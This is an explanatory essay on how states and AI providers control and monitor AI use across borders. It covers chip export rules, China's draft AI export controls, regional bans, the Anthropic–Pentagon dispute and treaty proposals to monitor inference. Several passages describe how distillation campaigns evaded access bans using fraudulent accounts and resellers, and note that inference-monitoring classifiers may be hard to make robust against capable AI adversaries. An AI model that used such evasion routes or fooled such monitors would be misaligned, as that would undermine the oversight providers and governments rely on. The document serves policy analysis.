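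A country can exercise control through its territory, its AI providers or its chip makers. It can apply its own law to every service offered on its territory, but its officers can't search an office abroad. Control over a provider applies to the company worldwide and can reach the text of queries, but only for that company's services. Control over chips affects many providers at once, including foreign ones, but it takes effect months or years before anyone sends a query and doesn't reveal what people ask.

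A country with no major AI developer can't order changes to how a model is trained, so its leverage is mainly over deployment. It can set conditions for selling the service to its residents and block providers that refuse. Italy's privacy regulator did this to ChatGPT in 2023, and OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later with new privacy notices and an age check. But Italy is a large market, and its regulator was enforcing EU law. A provider could leave a small country and lose little revenue, and some of that country's users would disguise their location or run a model themselves. Blocking also gives the government no information about queries unless the provider agrees to report it.

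### American chips in other countries' data centres

For years, the US controlled exports of advanced chips more strictly than remote access to them. In 2009 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to its export rules, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS also didn't consider it an export to let foreigners use software on an American server, as long as they couldn't download it or receive its code.

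A Chinese company that couldn't buy a restricted chip could therefore rent one in another country. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that the Singapore company Megaspeed International is suspected of selling Chinese companies this kind of access.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows this loophole. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone exporting or transferring advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also applies if a data centre starts serving such customers after receiving the chips.

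"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is calculated for each chip and then added up:

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

Nvidia's H200 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its score is about 15,800. The threshold therefore equals about 758 H200s, or 95 servers with eight chips each. One such server can run some of the largest open-weight models. A Chinese company could stay below the threshold and still serve many users, so the rule restricts large training runs and very large services more than ordinary inference.

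The count covers all data centres in a network that shares work, which makes it harder to avoid the threshold by spreading chips over several buildings. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned customers. In the earlier example, the US could therefore affect chip supplies to both the user's country and the data centre's.

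For all of this, a data centre operator mainly needs to know who its customers are and who owns them, which can be difficult if a customer hides behind a shell company. It doesn't need to read their queries. Morrison Foerster also calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of past arrangements "contestable", so operators may challenge them.

Chip export rules already depended partly on who owned the buyer. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that since 2023 exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries anywhere in the world. In January 2026 BIS began considering licences for some chips, such as the H200, case by case when the buyer is in China, but it kept a presumption of denial for Chinese-owned buyers elsewhere (Federal Register, 2026). The rules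 as written might therefore make it easier for a Chinese company to get an H200 for Shanghai than for its subsidiary in Singapore.

Sellers seeking more lenient license review must meet conditions that include customer checks and safeguards on remote access, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The US can thus use its control over chips to make foreign companies collect information about their users. However, these checks cover the customer's identity, not the content of queries.

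### China's draft export controls

China's proposed export controls concern who may run its models abroad. On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government published a draft that would restrict or ban exports of 23 AI technologies. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It also exempts technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers.

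A model would be restricted if it used at least 10²⁶ operations, had at least 2 trillion parameters or ranked among the world's top ten, according to 荣 (2026), in the Chinese magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*. ERNIE 5.0, from the Chinese company Baidu, has more than 2 trillion parameters and, as a closed model, would not qualify for the open-source exemption. Models trained on especially sensitive national data could not be exported at all, and neither could agents for defence or critical infrastructure, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

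Under these rules, a Brazilian company could send queries to ERNIE 5.0 through Baidu's service, but Baidu would need a licence to install the model on the Brazilian company's servers. The Chinese government presents the controls as a way to protect national security and prevent misuse. The controls would also tend to keep Chinese companies in charge of the machines that run China's best closed models, which would let those companies see the queries.

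This would not apply to models that Chinese companies release openly. On 22 October an account affiliated with Chinese state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). Anyone who downloads such a model can run it without sending queries to China.

The public consultation closed on 15 November, and companies must register certain transfers until the rules are final. AsiaOne cites a Reuters report from July that Chinese officials had discussed going further by restricting foreigners' access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. If the restrictions also covered hosted services, Chinese providers would no longer be able to monitor foreign users who moved to other companies.

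### Providers' own bans

American providers also decide which countries to serve. Anthropic does not offer commercial access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) gives national security as the reason. Since 2024, OpenAI has blocked developers in unsupported countries, including China, from using its API. These bans are company policies, so they can change without new legislation.

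A regional ban limits who can use a model, but it makes the remaining use from that region harder to understand. Honest people mostly stay away or use a local service. Those who still want access usually have to hide where they are, often by paying a company that resells access through many accounts. A student in Shanghai who wants help with homework may use the same accounts as a laboratory that is copying the model, and banning the reseller cuts off both.

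### Distillation as a test

A provider can see much of a distillation campaign run from another country but can do little about it afterwards. Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, is a common technique that companies also use to make smaller versions of their own models. Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing models.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

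| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Abilities it targeted |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming, using tools |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, using tools, programming, vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, politically safe replies |

That averages roughly 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks. The prompts could look ordinary too, and a typical one asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. The campaigns stood out because hundreds of accounts sent tens of thousands of variations of such prompts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

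Account data then helped Anthropic work out who was responsible. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent traffic at coordinated times. Anthropic used metadata to trace some of these accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek, and it matched metadata from Moonshot's accounts to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also compared internet addresses, and other companies that had seen the same activity corroborated its findings. Its announcement contained no logs or technical indicators, so outsiders can't check the attributions.

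Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This is unusually good evidence of what monitoring can reveal, because outsiders normally learn about a competitor's training only after the competitor releases a model.

OpenAI made a similar accusation that month in a memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives. It said that users of accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and used its models for distillation.

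In September the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six companies of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Their advisory, *Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), adds Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to Anthropic's list. The agencies write that the Chinese government probably knew about the extraction, and they call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

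The evidence that distillation happened is stronger than the evidence that it mattered much. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek are a tiny amount of text compared with what is used to pre-train a large model. They could still matter in later training, where a small amount of good data can have a large effect. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with its own R1, to train much smaller models to reason.

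Some of the agencies' dates are also wrong or at least confusing. The agencies say DeepSeek copied models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after DeepSeek released R1 in January. Later versions of V3 might explain part of the list, but they don't explain the stated dates.

China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations the day after the agencies made them. According to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, a spokesperson called them groundless and said distillation was a neutral technique that developers use everywhere, including in the US. The ministry also threatened countermeasures if the US used distillation as a pretext for acting against Chinese companies. The technique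 is common, but that does not answer the accusation that companies used fraudulent accounts to get around a ban.

Monitoring helped Anthropic find these accounts, but it gave Anthropic no way to recover the answers they had already collected or to force a company in Beijing to delete them. Moonshot was named in February, and Anthropic did not release Claude Fable 5 until June. If the agencies are right that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, being named did not stop the company.

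The agencies recommend that AI companies, cloud platforms and resellers share what they see, because a campaign spread across several of them may look small to each. They also suggest subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers so that the data is less useful. An innocent customer, such as a company testing a chatbot with thousands of similar prompts, could then get worse answers without knowing why.

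### When monitoring serves another state

Monitoring may work well on a foreign service without helping the user's own government. According to its privacy policy, DeepSeek stores users' data in China, where the law requires organisations to cooperate with national intelligence work. If the Brazilian engineer asked DeepSeek about the pump, the company could log and screen the query. The Chinese authorities might be able to get it, but Brazil would depend on their help or the company's voluntary cooperation.

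The two governments might also want to find different things. Brazil would presumably want to know about a planned attack on its water supply. A foreign intelligence service might be more interested in how the pump worked, or in the engineer's access to it. Requiring every provider to keep logs could therefore make a country less safe if its officials and engineers used services that a hostile state controls.

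Brazilians who use ChatGPT also depend on another country's law. US agencies usually need a warrant from an independent judge to get these users' chats, whereas Chinese law offers fewer independent checks. Brazil has benefited from American monitoring at least once, when the FBI forwarded OpenAI's report about the Brazilian farmer.

A country can use its control over whether a foreign service is available there to learn about that service. In 2025 South Korea's privacy regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to a company affiliated with ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, without their consent. DeepSeek suspended new downloads in South Korea for about two months and stopped the transfers. The regulator could insist on changes because DeepSeek wanted to return to the South Korean market. It would have had far less influence over a company with no interest in operating there.

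### Governments as customers

When a government buys a hosted model, a private company may be able to monitor the state, which reverses the usual relationship. In early 2026 this led to a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense. Anthropic's terms barred the department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, but the department wanted to be able to use it for any lawful purpose.

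Anthropic refused to drop the two limits. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label associated with foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures in March. In April, however, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

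The department argued that elected officials and the law, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces operate. Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that the law had not kept up with the surveillance that AI makes possible. Both arguments have some merit. A company that could switch off a military system during a war would have a great deal of power over national defence, and a government that accepted no limits but its own could use the same model against its citizens.

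Monitoring gave Anthropic little ability to enforce its limits on military use. An Anthropic executive told the court that the company could neither see what military users typed nor shut off a model already deployed on the government's systems. The limits therefore depended on the contract, on what Claude had been trained to refuse and on whether officials kept their word.

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within hours of Trump's order. It said that its models would run only in the cloud, that it would keep control of its safety systems and that employees with security clearances would be involved. This arrangement gives OpenAI a better chance of noticing a breach. But the work is classified, so outsiders would have to trust OpenAI and the department to tell them about one.

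### Treaties that would monitor inference

States could agree to let each other check what their AI chips are doing. The US and China are far from such an agreement, though in September 2026 they set up a dialogue and a channel for communicating about incidents involving advanced AI, according to AsiaOne.

The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that AI much smarter than humans would probably cause human extinction. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the US and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and supervise those between 10²² and 10²⁴, but people could keep using existing models.

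To enforce this, the coalition would first find the world's AI chips by combining sales records, intelligence, power data and inspections. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Inspectors with physical access would check whether the chips were training new models or running existing ones. The coalition would also develop tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips so that it would need fewer inspections.

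Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how hard inference would be to monitor. It is already hard to tell apart from training, since ordinary inference can look like training on a power meter. Reinforcement learning makes this harder, because the model spends much of the training run producing answers, as it would for a customer.

The draft would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer. A laboratory could have thousands of copies of a permitted model do such research, and an inspector who checked only the type of work would see ordinary inference. To detect the research, someone would have to examine the queries. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists classifiers for inference as a possible mechanism, but warns that checks that withstand highly capable AI adversaries may be very difficult to build.

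Neither the US nor China would want the other to read its companies' and citizens' queries. They could agree on a classifier that ran in a sealed processor and reported only violations, but they would have to trust the hardware and keep updating the classifier as people found ways around it. This is difficult even for a hospital and its AI provider, which have a contract and a shared legal system.

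Small groups of chips would remain outside the system. Sixteen H100s together have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to run a trillion-parameter model with each parameter stored in eight bits. The draft allows this because its main purpose is to prevent the training of more powerful models. Someone could still use an existing open-weight model to attack a water system without an inspector seeing the queries.
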